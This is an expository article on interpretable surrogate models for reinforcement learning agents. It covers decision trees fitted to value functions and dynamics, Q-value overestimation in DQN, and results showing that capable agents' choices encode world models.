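# Interpretable surrogate models of reinforcement learning value functions and environment dynamics

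## Value functions, dynamics and surrogate models

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to act in an environment that gives numerical rewards. The environment may be a video game, a simulated car or a real robot arm. An interpretable surrogate model is a simple model, such as a decision tree or a short equation, that stands in for a trained agent. Researchers fit it to records of the agent's behavior and then study it to learn about the agent. Many surrogates predict only the agent's next action. A smaller body of work fits them to the value function, which gives the reward an agent can expect to collect from a given point on, or to the dynamics, which govern how the environment's state changes from one moment to the next. Most of the experiments use small control tasks and date from before 2025.

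### The Markov decision process

Researchers usually describe an agent and its environment together as a Markov decision process, or MDP. At each time step, the agent takes an action a in the current state s, then receives a reward r as the environment moves to a new state s′. The environment's dynamics are its transition probabilities p(s′, r | s, a), which give the probability of each possible next state and reward given the current state and action. An MDP also has a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, that sets how much less a later reward counts than an immediate one.

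"Markov" means that the probabilities depend only on the present state and action, so the state has to contain everything about the past that affects the future. A car's position alone is not enough, because where the car will be in a second also depends on its speed. A plain MDP assumes that the agent sees the full state, but real agents often see less. Kevin Murphy's overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of an agent in a maze that sees only what is in front of it, so the same view of a door could come from many places.

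Surrogate builders often also assume that the state variables are meaningful to a reader. *TRIPLETREE* (Bewley and Lawry, 2020) requires each one to have a straightforward meaning, such as a physical quantity. A reader can understand a tree that splits on "speed below 0.05" but learns very little from one that splits on the brightness of a single pixel, however well it predicts.

### Returns, policies and value functions

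The return is the sum of the rewards from a given moment on, with each later reward shrunk by a further factor of γ:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

In a simple example, an agent moves right through a corridor of four states and leaves at the far end, receiving rewards of 1, 7, 1 and 1 for its four moves. With γ = 0.9, the return from the first state is 1 + 0.9 × 7 + 0.81 × 1 + 0.729 × 1, or about 8.84. Working backwards is easier because each return equals the next reward plus γ times the return that follows it (Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γGₜ₊₁). The last state has a return of 1, the third has 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9, the second has 7 + 0.9 × 1.9 = 8.71, and the first again has about 8.84. Without discounting (γ = 1), the returns from left to right are 10, 9, 2 and 1.

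Discounting keeps the return finite when a task never ends, provided that γ is below 1 and the rewards are bounded. It also favours reaching rewards sooner. In *Reinforcement Learning*, Murphy gives the example of an agent with γ = 0.99 that earns a single reward of 1 at its goal. Its return is 0.99¹⁵ = 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17. The quantity 1 − γ can also be interpreted as the chance that the interaction ends at the next step. An agent with γ = 0.95 then has an effective horizon of about 20 steps, or two seconds if each step lasts a tenth of a second. At γ = 0, the agent maximises only the immediate reward.

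A policy π is the rule by which the agent chooses. It gives a probability π(a|s) to each action a in each state s, and a deterministic policy puts all the probability on one action. Once there is a policy, there is an expected return, and this comes in two versions:

- Vπ(s) is the expected return from state s when the agent follows π from there on.
- Qπ(s, a) is the expected return when the agent takes action a in state s and follows π only afterwards.

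Suppose the agent in the corridor could also wait one step for no reward. In the third state, with γ = 0.9, moving right has a Q of 1.9, and waiting once before moving on has a Q of 0 + 0.9 × 1.9 = 1.71. Unlike V, Q therefore assigns a value to an action that the agent never takes.

Value, policy and dynamics depend on one another through the Bellman equation:

Vπ(s) = Σ π(a|s) p(s′, r | s, a) [r + γVπ(s′)]

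The sum runs over every action, next state and reward. The value of a state is the average reward of the next step plus the discounted average value of the state that follows. When γ is below 1, the policy and the function p fully determine the value function, so it contains no additional information about the world. It does provide the result of a great deal of computation that a person looking at the policy would otherwise have to do in their head.

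If an agent always picks the action with the highest Q value, its policy can be looked up in a table of its Q values. The survey *Deep Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for High-Dimensional Problems, a Survey* (2020) points out that this relation weakens once neural networks approximate the value and the policy. Many agents have a separate network for each, and the two need not agree exactly.

### Estimated values and obtained returns

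Researchers cannot observe Vπ directly outside small problems, because it is an average over all possible futures. A researcher fitting a surrogate to "the value function" therefore chooses between two substitutes, which can differ greatly. One is the agent's own estimate, which is its value network's output for a given state. The other is the return the agent obtained after visiting that state.

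The best-known demonstration of overestimated values concerns the deep Q-network (DQN), an agent that learned to play Atari video games from the screen. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) averaged the network's value estimates over evaluation phases of 125,000 steps. They then ran the best policies from training and compared the estimates with the total discounted rewards those policies earned. The two would match if the estimates were unbiased. In the six games they plotted, DQN's estimates ended up consistently too high, and in two games the excess was so large that they needed a logarithmic scale.

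The overestimation comes from the maximum in DQN's training target. DQN trains its estimate for one state towards the reward plus γ times the highest estimated Q in the next state, and the highest of several noisy estimates tends to be one that is too high. Suppose two actions are both truly worth 5, and the network estimates them at 6 and 4. The estimates are right on average, but their maximum is 6. Van Hasselt and colleagues proved more generally that if m actions have equal true values, and the estimates are right on average but have a mean squared error of C, then the maximum is too high by at least √(C/(m − 1)). In the example, m = 2 and C = 1, so this bound is 1, which equals the actual error in the maximum. The error then spreads to earlier states, because the inflated estimate becomes part of their training targets.

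An agent can overestimate badly and still play well. If every estimate were too high by the same amount, the agent would rank the actions in the same order and behave the same way. In practice the errors are uneven, and in the 2015 experiments scores fell when the overestimation set in. The proposed remedy, Double DQN, picks the next action with the current network and evaluates it with an older copy. This brought the estimates much closer to the returns, but the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still lists remaining estimation error as a limit of the method. Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025), in *Deep Double Q-learning*, attribute the remaining overestimation to Double DQN training only one value function directly, which leaves its two estimators correlated. Their method, which trains two, beat Double DQN on 47 of 57 Atari games and reduced the overestimation further, though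 they do not claim to have removed it.

Value estimates are sometimes accurate. *Sigmoid-Weighted Linear Units for Neural Network Function Approximation in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) compared learned action values with discounted returns along whole episodes of the games Asterix and Asteroids and found a very close match, apart from a few short stretches. In SZ-Tetris, a hard variant of Tetris, the estimates matched well in episodes of average length but were too high in short ones. This need not be a fault in the network, because a value is an expectation and an episode that ends early has gone worse than expected. A single return is a noisy sample of the value, so a surrogate fitted to returns has to average over many of them.

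What to fit a surrogate to depends on the question. A surrogate fitted to the value network's output describes the agent's estimates, including their errors, while one fitted to returns describes how well the agent performs. Only returns are available for an agent without a value network. Bewley and Lawry use returns, which they compute from the recorded rewards, so their method works equally well for a hand-programmed agent.

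### Environment, closed loop and internal model

"Dynamics" is ambiguous too. The environment's own dynamics are the probabilities p(s′ | s, a), and they stay the same whoever is acting. When a particular agent does the acting, its policy settles how often each action occurs, and the states then follow one another with probabilities of their own:

Pπ(s′ | s) = Σ π(a|s) p(s′ | s, a), summed over the actions a

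Closed-loop dynamics are the state transitions that result when an agent follows a fixed policy. *A Succinct Summary of Reinforcement Learning* (2023) states that an MDP together with a fixed policy yields a Markov process over states alone. Suppose an agent is in a corridor with a slippery floor, where an attempt to move right succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the agent where it was. An agent that tries to move right nine times in ten, and otherwise waits, advances with probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. An agent that always tries advances with probability 0.8, although the floor is just as slippery.

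Records of an agent at work are closed-loop data, meaning that the agent's own policy chose the actions. If the agent never waits, the records don't show what waiting would do, and collecting more of them won't help. A surrogate of the closed-loop dynamics can therefore predict accurately where this agent goes but be useless for predicting what would happen with a different agent, or with the same agent after retraining.

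Some agents also contain a model of the environment. The 2020 survey of deep model-based reinforcement learning distinguishes model-based agents, which use experience to build a model of transitions and rewards and then use that model to find a policy, from model-free agents, which learn a policy from experience without building such a model. An internal model may be wrong in exactly the situations where the agent fails, and finding those errors requires querying the model itself. A tree fitted to recorded state changes captures what the environment did under the agent's control, and a model-free agent has no explicit transition model to compare the tree with.

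### How CART grows a tree

Much of the work on surrogates relies on decision trees, and the standard way to grow one is CART (classification and regression trees), which Leo Breiman and colleagues published in 1984. CART starts from a table in which each row holds the numerical features of one recorded state and one label to predict. The label can be a category, such as the action, or a number, such as the return.

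All the rows begin in a single node, the root. CART tries every feature and every useful threshold, and each combination divides the rows in two: those below the threshold and those at or above it. It scores a division by how far it lowers the impurity, a measure of how much the labels in a node differ among themselves:

reduction = I(node) − [n₀ I(part 0) + n₁ I(part 1)] / n

Here I is the impurity, n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of rows in the two parts, and n is their total. CART keeps the division with the largest reduction in impurity and repeats the search inside each part. It stops at a limit that the user sets, such as a maximum tree depth. Without a limit, it could keep splitting until the labels in every leaf were identical, and the tree might then be no simpler than the table. Each leaf predicts the mean of its labels if they are numbers and the most common label if they are categories.

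For numeric targets, the impurity is the variance, the average squared distance from the mean. Bewley and Lawry write it equivalently as half the average squared difference between pairs of rows, which shows more plainly that it measures disagreement within a node. For categorical targets, CART uses the Gini impurity, 1 − Σp², where p is the share of each category in the node. A node whose rows all have the same action scores 1 − 1² = 0. Two actions in equal shares score 0.5, and a three-to-one mixture scores 1 − (0.5625 + 0.0625) = 0.375.

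Now take the four corridor states, with their undiscounted returns of 10, 9, 2 and 1. The mean is 5.5 and the variance is (20.25 + 12.25 + 12.25 + 20.25) / 4 = 16.25. There are three places to cut:

| Cut | Returns on either side | Weighted variance after the cut | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the first state | 10 / 9, 2, 1 | 9.5 | 6.75 |
| After the second state | 10, 9 / 2, 1 | 0.25 | 16 |
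| After the third state | 10, 9, 2 / 1 | 9.5 | 6.75 |

CART splits in the middle, separating the states before the large reward from those after it. The resulting tree has two leaves, which predict 9.5 and 1.5.

The regions a tree learns depend on the label it is trained to predict. If CART is trained on the same four states with the agent's action as the label, it makes no splits, because the agent moves right in all of them and the impurity at the root is already zero. The tree is a single leaf that correctly predicts "right" for every state. A tree for the change in position would not split either, since every move shifts the agent by one place. Conversely, an action tree may need to separate states that a value tree can group together. For example, a car slightly left of its lane's centre and a car slightly right of it may have almost the same value but need opposite steering.

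CART has two limitations. It is greedy, so it makes the best cut available at each step without checking whether a worse one would allow better cuts later. Each cut also tests one feature against one threshold, so every leaf covers a box with sides parallel to the axes of the state space. The tree therefore needs a staircase of many small cuts to approximate a diagonal boundary, which can easily occur between position and speed.

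### Surrogates and agents built to be readable

The DQN of 2015 had about 1.5 million parameters, and a person could read all of them without learning why it chose a particular action, such as moving left. People who need an explanation can either fit a simple model to the network or train a simple agent to replace it.

Inherently understandable policies and surrogate policies are easy to confuse because both may be small trees that map a state to an action. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) sorts the literature by this difference. A policy is inherently understandable when its form, such as a set of rules or an equation, lets a reader follow each decision. A surrogate is a second, readable policy that imitates an opaque one. Among works that aim at a readable policy, the survey, which covers papers up to 2024, lists 54 with inherently understandable policies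 and 34 with surrogates, half of which are decision trees.

Bewley (2020) argued in *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box Agent?* that a tree meant to replace an agent should be judged differently from one meant to explain it. Suppose a driving agent crashes at one particular bend. A replacement tree should get round the bend, since the original agent is only a teacher and can be discarded after training, whereas an explanatory tree should predict the crash. An explanatory tree that drives better than the agent hides the flaw it was meant to reveal. Bewley calls an explanatory surrogate a "scientific instrument" and compares deploying one to fielding sports analytics software in a soccer match. He criticizes several earlier papers for fitting a tree to match an agent and then evaluating it by the reward it earned.

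He also concluded that a model must output actions if it will replace an agent, but a model used only to explain the agent can instead predict the agent's value function or the environment's transitions.

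## Why model values and transitions as well as actions

Of the 17 decision-tree surrogates listed in Saulières's survey, only two output Q values, and the others output an action. This imbalance is partly due to the survey's categories, which class these trees as surrogates of a policy and place other models elsewhere. A neighbouring category covers surrogates of the environment, but the survey describes all 16 works there as modifying only the state space, by grouping or redescribing states. That description is too narrow for at least one of them, TripleTree, which also stores values and transitions. Graph-shaped surrogates represent dynamics more often. In most of the nine that the survey lists, an edge represents an action and the state change that follows it.

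### Discarded rewards and discarded order

A record of an agent's behavior lists the state, action and reward at each time step, in order. A policy-only tree uses just the states and actions. CART would grow the same tree if the rewards were deleted and the rows shuffled.

Bewley and Lawry argue that such a tree alone leaves many reasonable questions about an agent unanswered. A reader needs the rewards to work out how well the agent will do from a given state, and the order to tell where it will go next or which states it can reach. Bewley and Lawry count one of their own earlier papers among the works that model only the next action. They attribute this limit to how people grow and fill decision trees, not to the tree form itself, since a leaf can hold an expected return or a typical state change as easily as an action.

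Many explanations of agents concern one decision at one moment. A saliency map, for example, marks the parts of the input that most affected an action, and a counterfactual names a change of state that would have led to a different action. In *Summarising and Comparing Agent Dynamics with Contrastive Spatiotemporal Abstraction*, Bewley, Lawry and Richards (2022) agree that such explanations give valuable insight but argue that they overlook dynamics, which set control apart from other kinds of learning. An agent's action helps determine the next state it meets, whereas an image classifier's label for one picture has no effect on the next picture. Bewley and colleagues want a summary to answer the question "when you go here, what happens next?"

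They also suggest why researchers had given agents comparatively little attention. Successive records are not independent samples, the agent's past experience shapes its current policy, and exploration adds random actions. Control also lacks a clear notion of predictive accuracy. The paper lists TripleTree's counterfactual explanations among the single-moment methods, so a model can contain transitions and still produce explanations that do not use them.

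### One policy on two bridges

A small invented case shows how much can differ behind the same policy. A delivery robot stands on a path, one step from a narrow bridge. It can go forward or wait, and waiting earns nothing. Going forward from the path brings it to the bridge. Going forward from the bridge takes it either to the far side, for a reward of 10, or into the river, for a reward of −10, and the episode ends. On a dry bridge the crossing succeeds nine times in ten, and on an icy bridge six times in ten. With γ = 0.9, the outcomes are:

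| | Dry bridge | Icy bridge |
|---|---|---|
| Best action in both states | forward | forward |
| Value at the bridge | 8 | 2 |
| Value on the path | 7.2 | 1.8 |
| Chance of ending in the river | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Going forward beats waiting in both environments, so a well-trained robot has the same policy in each. An action tree fitted to either robot is a single leaf that predicts "forward", and it has perfect fidelity. Yet four times as many robots end up in the river when the bridge is icy. The action tree therefore wouldn't help someone decide whether to send the robot out in winter.

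Other changes to the environment would also leave the tree the same. If the reward for a delivery on the dry bridge were 5 instead of 10, the value at the bridge would drop from 8 to 3.5, but the robot would still go forward. Adding railings would make the river unreachable, again without changing the tree. No amount of extra data on the robot's actions would distinguish these environments. The four-state corridor showed a similar problem within a single environment, where returns varied although the action was constant.

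### Objections and replies

A policy and a simulator together determine the value function, as the Bellman equation shows, so a surrogate gives no new information to someone who has both. They can estimate the value of any state by starting the agent there, running it many times and averaging the returns. For one particular state, this is a better method than reading a surrogate.

Estimating values from simulator runs can take many runs. On the icy bridge, where the return is either 10 or −10, the standard deviation is about 9.8, so reducing the standard error of the average to 0.5 takes nearly 400 runs. Each additional state needs its own runs, and the result is a long list of numbers. A value tree fitted to those runs would show where in the state space the value changes, and by how much. The simulator is therefore a good source of training data for a surrogate, but a summary is still needed.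 Bewley and colleagues point out that if people watch the runs instead, general insight depends on their correctly interpreting the particular demonstrations they happened to see.

Many people who want to understand an agent have no simulator. Bewley and Lawry assume an observer who has only records of the agent's interaction with its environment. Such an observer can't make up for missing values and transitions by combining an action tree with guesses about the environment. Even with a simulator, running the tree in place of the agent would measure the tree's performance rather than the agent's, and one wrong action could take the tree to states that the agent never visits.

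A second objection is that people can read only so many leaves, and each leaf used for values or transitions is unavailable for actions. Experiments with TripleTree confirm this tradeoff. On a simple driving task, the tree grown for a single target had the lowest error on that target. A tree that weighted all three targets equally was further behind on actions and state changes at around 50 to 100 leaves, but ended up with almost the same error. The gap on value remained larger.

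Growing the tree on actions alone and then storing the average return in each leaf would avoid the extra leaves, but a leaf could then average over states that have little in common. In the corridor, the single leaf would hold an average return of 5.5, which is wrong for all four states. Fitting a separate tree to each target gives each one its lowest error, though the reader then has three different sets of regions to learn. Bewley and Lawry prefer a single tree, but separate trees would answer their objection to policy-only surrogates equally well.

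The third objection is that observing an agent from outside reveals only part of how it works. Bewley and Lawry concede this at the start of their paper, calling such analysis "inherently limited" and citing Noam Chomsky's 1959 review of B. F. Skinner's *Verbal Behavior*, which attacked behaviourist accounts of language. Suppose two robots cross the icy bridge in the same way, but one robot's value network gives the bridge a value of 2 and the other's gives it 9. Their records of states, actions, returns and transitions could be identical, in which case a tree fitted to those records could not tell the robots apart.

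Bewley and Lawry reply that outside analysis can still help people validate safety-critical systems and build trust in them, and that it works even where nobody understands the agent's internal mechanism or researchers have no access to it. The reply seems adequate for validation, because a tester mainly wants to know what the agent does and with what result. The objection also applies at least as strongly to a policy-only surrogate, which relies on the same outside view but uses less of it. Trust is harder to settle by argument, since it depends on how people respond to the models. Bewley's 2024 doctoral thesis, *Tree Models for Interpretable Agents*, lists thorough user evaluations in real-world domains among the work still to do.

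### Reading transitions off an agent's choices

Actions alone can carry information about dynamics, contrary to what the argument so far suggests. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved that the choices of a sufficiently capable agent determine the transition probabilities of its environment to within a known error. They derive a model of the environment from the agent's policy and goal, and compare this with two older problems. Planning derives a policy from a goal and a model, and inverse reinforcement learning infers a goal from a policy and a model.

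The proof assumes that the environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions, that its transition probabilities never change, and that some sequence of actions leads from any state to any other. It also assumes that the agent sees the full state, doesn't randomise, and chooses each action based on the goal it is given and the history so far. There is no reward function, and the agent either achieves the goal or fails.

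A goal can require the agent to be in a certain state, or to take a certain action, now, at the next step or eventually. It can also require a sequence of these, and the number of requirements in the sequence is the goal's depth. Some goals can be met by completing any one of several sequences. For every goal up to some depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable chance. If the best possible agent would achieve a goal with probability 0.8, an agent with δ = 0.1 must achieve it with probability at least 0.72. The proof assumes nothing about how the agent learned or how it works inside.

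Suppose that someone wants to find the probability p that the robot's crossing succeeds, but can see only the robot's actions. Suppose also that the robot accepts goals, and that somebody carries it back to the path after every crossing or fall so that it can try again. It is given a goal that it can meet in either of two ways: go forward now and then succeed in at most k of ten crossings, or wait now and then succeed in more than k of them. Its first action commits it to one of these alternatives. It can't then influence how many crossings succeed, because the goal requires the same action at the bridge each time, so the best it can do is pick the more likely alternative at the start.

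The number of successes follows a binomial distribution, which gives these chances:

| k | Icy: chance of at most k | Icy: better choice | Dry: chance of at most k | Dry: better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.37 | more than 5 | 0.002 | more than 5 |
| 6 | 0.62 | at most 6 | 0.01 | more than 6 |
| 7 | 0.83 | at most 7 | 0.07 | more than 7 |
| 8 | 0.95 | at most 8 | 0.26 | more than 8 |
| 9 | 0.99 | at most 9 | 0.65 | at most 9 |

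As k rises, the optimal robot switches from "more than k" to "at most k" at 6 on the icy bridge and at 9 on the dry one. Dividing by the ten attempts gives the true probabilities, 0.6 and 0.9. The two robots behave differently under these goals, even though they behave identically when they make deliveries. In general, the switch comes at the median number of successes, which is within one of the average, so more attempts give a more precise estimate.

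A less reliable agent may switch early or late. It can choose the less likely alternative only if that alternative is at least (1 − δ) times as likely as the other. With δ = 0.1, the robot on the icy bridge must still switch at 6, but with δ = 0.5, it could switch anywhere from 5 to 7.

### How accurate the recovered model is

Richens and colleagues turn this slack into a bound on the difference between the estimate p̂ and the true probability p:

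|p̂ − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Here n is the goal depth, and a goal with N attempts has a depth of 2N + 1. For the icy bridge, with p = 0.6, and a robot with δ = 0.1, ten attempts give a depth of 21 and an estimate within about 0.16 of the truth. With 100 attempts, the depth is 201 and the error is at most about 0.05. For a much weaker robot, with δ = 0.9, the error at that depth could reach about 0.15, but 900 attempts would again limit it to about 0.05. An agent that often fails can therefore still determine an accurate model, provided that its guarantee extends to very long goals.

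The bound is weak for rare events. For a transition with probability 0.01, the error bound for the same robot with δ = 0.1 and 100 attempts is 0.0105, which is larger than the probability itself. Richens and colleagues conclude that an imperfect agent, or one with limited goal depth, may never have needed to learn some rare transitions. The theorem therefore helps least with rare accidents, which are often what a safety reviewer most wants to know about.

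The experiment used random environments with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents learned from between 500 and 10,000 steps of random experience, and the procedure for recovering the probabilities used only their choices. For goals of depth 50, the average error fell from 0.157 for the least experienced agents to 0.034 for the most experienced. Raising the depth to 600 barely helped with the least experienced agents, whose error was still 0.155, presumably because they had learned little more that the procedure could recover. Every agent failed completely on some goals, so none met the theorem's competence condition, but the estimates were still good on average. All of these agents planned with an explicit learned model. The experiment therefore shows that the procedure can recover such a model from choices, but it did not include a model-free agent.

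Richens and colleagues also prove that the theorem cannot extend to myopic agents, which are competent only at goals about the very next step. If every action in an environment has the same effect, any action is optimal for such a goal whatever the transition probability is, so we can't rule out any value between 0 and 1 from the agent's choices. The theorem also excludes an agent that pursues a single fixed task and accepts no other goals, since nobody can give it the either-or goals. Where the theorem does apply, it establishes only that the policy encodes a model of the environment, not that the agent uses this model to plan.

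### Randomised agents and hidden states

Two of the assumptions are restrictive in practice, because many agents randomise their actions and many see only part of the state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions.

For a randomised agent, the procedure looks at which first action has the higher probability. The result now requires δ below 0.5, because an agent with δ = 0.5 could toss a fair coin at every either-or goal and still achieve at least half of the best success rate, so its choices would provide no evidence. The bound is also looser, at about 0.08 for the icy bridge with 100 attempts and δ = 0.1, compared with 0.05 for an agent that doesn't randomise. The error still shrinks towards zero as the number of attempts grows.

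Cifuentes proves the same bound for agents that see only part of the state, and even for agents that cannot tell any two states apart, which he admits is counterintuitive. The bound still holds because the goals refer to the true states and set no time limit. After its first action, the agent can wander at random and will eventually take the right action in the right state. Each time it does, the outcome depends only on p. The agent can therefore achieve the goal without noticing. Only the first decision takes knowledge, because the agent has to get the odds right to make it correctly.

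This makes the extension narrower than it sounds. If the goals referred to the agent's observations instead of the true states, an agent that saw nothing could be optimal without knowing anything about the environment. Cifuentes also notes that a penalty for taking too long might make the result false, since wandering at random would no longer be optimal. Both conditions are common in practice, because designers usually want an agent to finish quickly and can reward only what their sensors detect.

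His last result weakens the competence condition for agents that don't randomise. The original goals combine a huge number of alternative sequences, one for each possible order of successes and failures. Cifuentes needs only two alternatives per goal, a run of successes or a run of failures. On the icy bridge, an optimal robot prefers one success (0.6) to one failure (0.4), and one failure to two successes in a row (0.36). These two choices place p, the probability of success, between 0.5 and 0.62. The robot also prefers three successes in a row (0.216) to two failures in a row (0.16), which raises the lower limit to 0.57. Richens and colleagues had used these simpler goals in their experiment and described the resulting error bounds as weaker. Cifuentes proves that the error falls in proportion to log n/n, which is faster than the 1/√n of the original bound.

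### How informative actions are

Both results show that how much an agent's actions reveal about its environment depends on the range of goals behind them. The delivery robot has one goal and one best action, so it makes the same choices on either bridge. A robot that responds competently to many long goals reveals its environment through its actions. Bewley and Lawry's argument holds for the case they wrote about, in which an observer has recorded an agent at a fixed task, but it does not extend to all agents, because a policy can sometimes contain the dynamics.

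Even for an agent that accepts goals, the theorem applies to the agent's own policy, and a small tree fitted to that policy may lose the information. The estimate of p depends on the exact value of k at which the agent switches. If the tree switched at 8 instead of 6, the estimated success probability for the icy bridge would be 0.8. The tree would still match the agent at nine of the eleven values of k from 0 to 10, and its average fidelity over many other states and goals could be very high.

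The information is also hard to read in its original form. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state. If each goal allowed 100 attempts, a binary search over k would need about seven goals per combination, or some 14,000 in total. The researcher would then have a table of 2,000 probabilities, which they would still have to summarise before anyone could understand it. They would also need to know the rewards to compute any values.

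Giving an agent either-or goals has one clear advantage over fitting a surrogate to its records, which is that researchers can use the goals to query any action in any state, including actions that never appear in the records. For an agent trained on one task with one reward function, records are usually the only source of information, so predicting its expected returns or likely path requires modelling the returns and transitions directly.

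## Trees that imitate an agent's value function

Researchers used trees to represent value functions before deep reinforcement learning existed. In the 1990s, they built trees that an agent updated as it learned, and the tree was the agent's only estimate of expected return. Since 2018, several groups have built trees that imitate the outputs of a trained neural network. Only these later trees are surrogates, but they use many of the same construction methods as the earlier ones.

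### Trees that learn values directly

Andrew McCallum's U-tree (1996) divides the state space into leaves, and the agent treats all the states in a leaf as one abstract state. The tree starts as a single leaf. As the agent gains experience, the algorithm splits a leaf wherever a split would make the Q-values more accurate. William Uther and Manuela Veloso extended the method in 1998 to continuous features such as position and speed. Their continuous U-tree also stores the transitions observed in each leaf, uses them to estimate the probability of moving from one leaf to another, and then solves the resulting small MDP. According to *Toward Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning with Linear Model U-Trees* (Liu, Schulte and colleagues, 2018), building such a tree from raw data takes a lot of time and memory.

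Accurate Q-values can also take far more leaves than good decisions do. Roth, Topin and colleagues (2019), in *Conservative Q-Improvement*, therefore split a leaf only when the policy's expected return would rise by enough. Each leaf stores one Q-value per action. For every cut under consideration, the leaf also stores the Q-values that the two new leaves would have and how often the agent would visit them. The estimated gain from a cut is

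gain = v [v₀(max Q₀ − Q) + v₁(max Q₁ − Q)]

Here Q is the leaf's current value for the action just taken, max Q₀ and max Q₁ are the values of the best action on each side of the cut, v₀ and v₁ are the visit frequencies of the two sides, and v reflects how often the agent reaches the leaf. If the best gain exceeds a threshold, the leaf splits and the threshold returns to its starting value. Otherwise the threshold falls slightly.

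This rule gives no reason to split the four-state corridor, because moving right is the best action everywhere. If the single leaf holds the average return of 5.5, a cut in the middle would raise the estimate by 4 on one side and lower it by 4 on the other, and the two changes cancel if both sides are visited equally often. CART made that cut when its labels were the returns. A Conservative Q-Improvement tree has values in its leaves, but the policy determines the leaf boundaries, so each value may be an average over states with very different expected returns.

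Small trees can work well for an agent that only needs to choose good actions. Roth and colleagues tested their method on a simulated robot that must reach a goal without hitting obstacles. Over ten trials, their trees averaged 20 nodes and a reward of −18.6 per episode. An older method by Larry Pyeatt, which splits a leaf when its Q-values seem to come from two different distributions, averaged 194 nodes and a reward of −75.7. When Roth and colleagues limited Pyeatt's trees to about 20 nodes, the reward fell to about −103. They report detailed results only for this environment.

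### Building a Linear Model U-Tree

Liu and colleagues wanted to explain a fully trained DQN, and they describe their method as the first to copy a deep agent's Q-function into an interpretable model. They train the tree to reproduce the Q-value that the network outputs for each state and action, so the tree describes the network's estimates rather than the actual returns.

The tree's training states can come from two sources. In "experience training", the researchers keep every state and action from the network's own training and label them with the finished network. This takes a lot of storage, and outsiders rarely have access to the training records. In "active play", the finished network plays the game and the tree learns from the stream of transitions. The actions are all random at first, and the random share then falls to zero, so the tree also learns from states that a good player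 would avoid.

The method grows a separate tree for each action. Each leaf holds a linear formula in place of a single number:

Q(s, a) ≈ w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_J x_J

The x's are the state's features, and the w's are that leaf's weights. A tree with formulas in its leaves usually needs fewer leaves than one with constants, because one formula can fit a steady slope that constants could only approximate in steps.

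Gradient descent fits the weights. For each transition, it changes them slightly to reduce the squared difference between the formula's output and the network's Q-value. Suppose a leaf has one feature, with w₀ = 0 and w₁ = 3, and the current state has x₁ = 2. The formula gives 6 and the network gives 7, so the error is 1. With a step size of 0.1, w₀ rises by 0.1 × 1 to 0.1 and w₁ by 0.1 × 1 × 2 to 3.2. The formula now gives 6.5.

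If a batch of transitions improves a leaf's formula too little, the algorithm looks for the split that most reduces the variance of the Q-values, much as CART does. It splits each leaf at most once per batch, and both new leaves start with the old leaf's weights. Liu and colleagues also tried a statistical test that compares the whole distribution of Q-values on either side of a split, but it took far longer and worked no better. A leaf whose formula already fits well also stops improving, so the algorithm may split it unnecessarily, and it never merges leaves. Liu and colleagues list pruning as future work.

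The tree can also record transitions, as the continuous U-tree did. For each leaf and action, it then stores the average reward and how often each other leaf came next. The experiments measure only the Q-values and how well the tree plays.

### Errors and scores in three games

The tests used three simulated tasks. In Mountain Car, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth in a valley to reach the top of a hill. It loses a point at every step, and the episode ends after 200 steps, so a score of −200 means the car failed to reach the top. In Cart Pole, a cart moves left or right to keep a pole upright and earns a point for each step. Flappy Bird is a mobile game in which a bird flies between pipes, and the agent sees only images of 80 by 80 pixels.

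For comparison, Liu and colleagues trained CART and two versions of M5, a tree algorithm from 1992. The M5 regression tree has a constant in each leaf, and the M5 model tree has a linear formula. To measure how well the trees played, they had each one play 100 games, choosing the action with the highest predicted Q-value. The errors below are mean absolute differences from the network's Q-values.

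| | Mountain Car error | Mountain Car score | Cart Pole error | Cart Pole score | Flappy Bird error | Flappy Bird score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CART | 0.284 | −157.19 | 15.97 | 100.52 | 0.018 | 79.13 |
| M5 regression tree | 0.265 | −200.00 | 25.74 | 65.59 | 0.027 | 42.14 |
| M5 model tree | 0.183 | −178.72 | 19.06 | 49.99 | 0.016 | 78.26 |
| Linear Model U-Tree, training records | 0.467 | −154.57 | 13.83 | 145.80 | 0.019 | 97.62 |
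| Linear Model U-Tree, active play | 0.475 | −149.91 | 14.23 | 147.91 | 0.024 | 103.32 |
| The network itself | – | −126.43 | – | 175.52 | – | 123.42 |

The Linear Model U-Tree scored higher than the other trees in every game, but well below the network. A continuous U-tree trained from scratch scored −200 on Mountain Car and 20.93 on Cart Pole, so imitating a trained network worked much better than learning a tree directly. Liu and colleagues also tried FIMT, an existing method for growing model trees from streaming data. Its errors on Mountain Car were about eight times as large, and on Flappy Bird it took 29 minutes to process ten transitions.

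Trees with lower errors don't necessarily score higher. On Mountain Car, the M5 model tree has less than half the error of the Linear Model U-Tree but scores 24 points lower. The M5 regression tree also has a lower error than the Linear Model U-Tree, but it never reaches the hilltop.

### Early mistakes as an explanation

Liu and colleagues trace this gap to the training records. The agent makes many poor choices early in training, so the records contain many states and actions that it would later avoid. CART and M5 treat all records equally. The Linear Model U-Tree processes them in order, so the latest ones, recorded once the agent plays competently, influence its weights most. In the games, the CART and M5 trees tended to choose badly at critical moments, such as when the pole was tilting fast.

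The active-play results fit this explanation. The tree scored slightly better in all three games when it learned from the fully trained network's play, even though it trained on only 30,000 transitions, compared with 150,000 training records on Mountain Car and 70,000 on Cart Pole.

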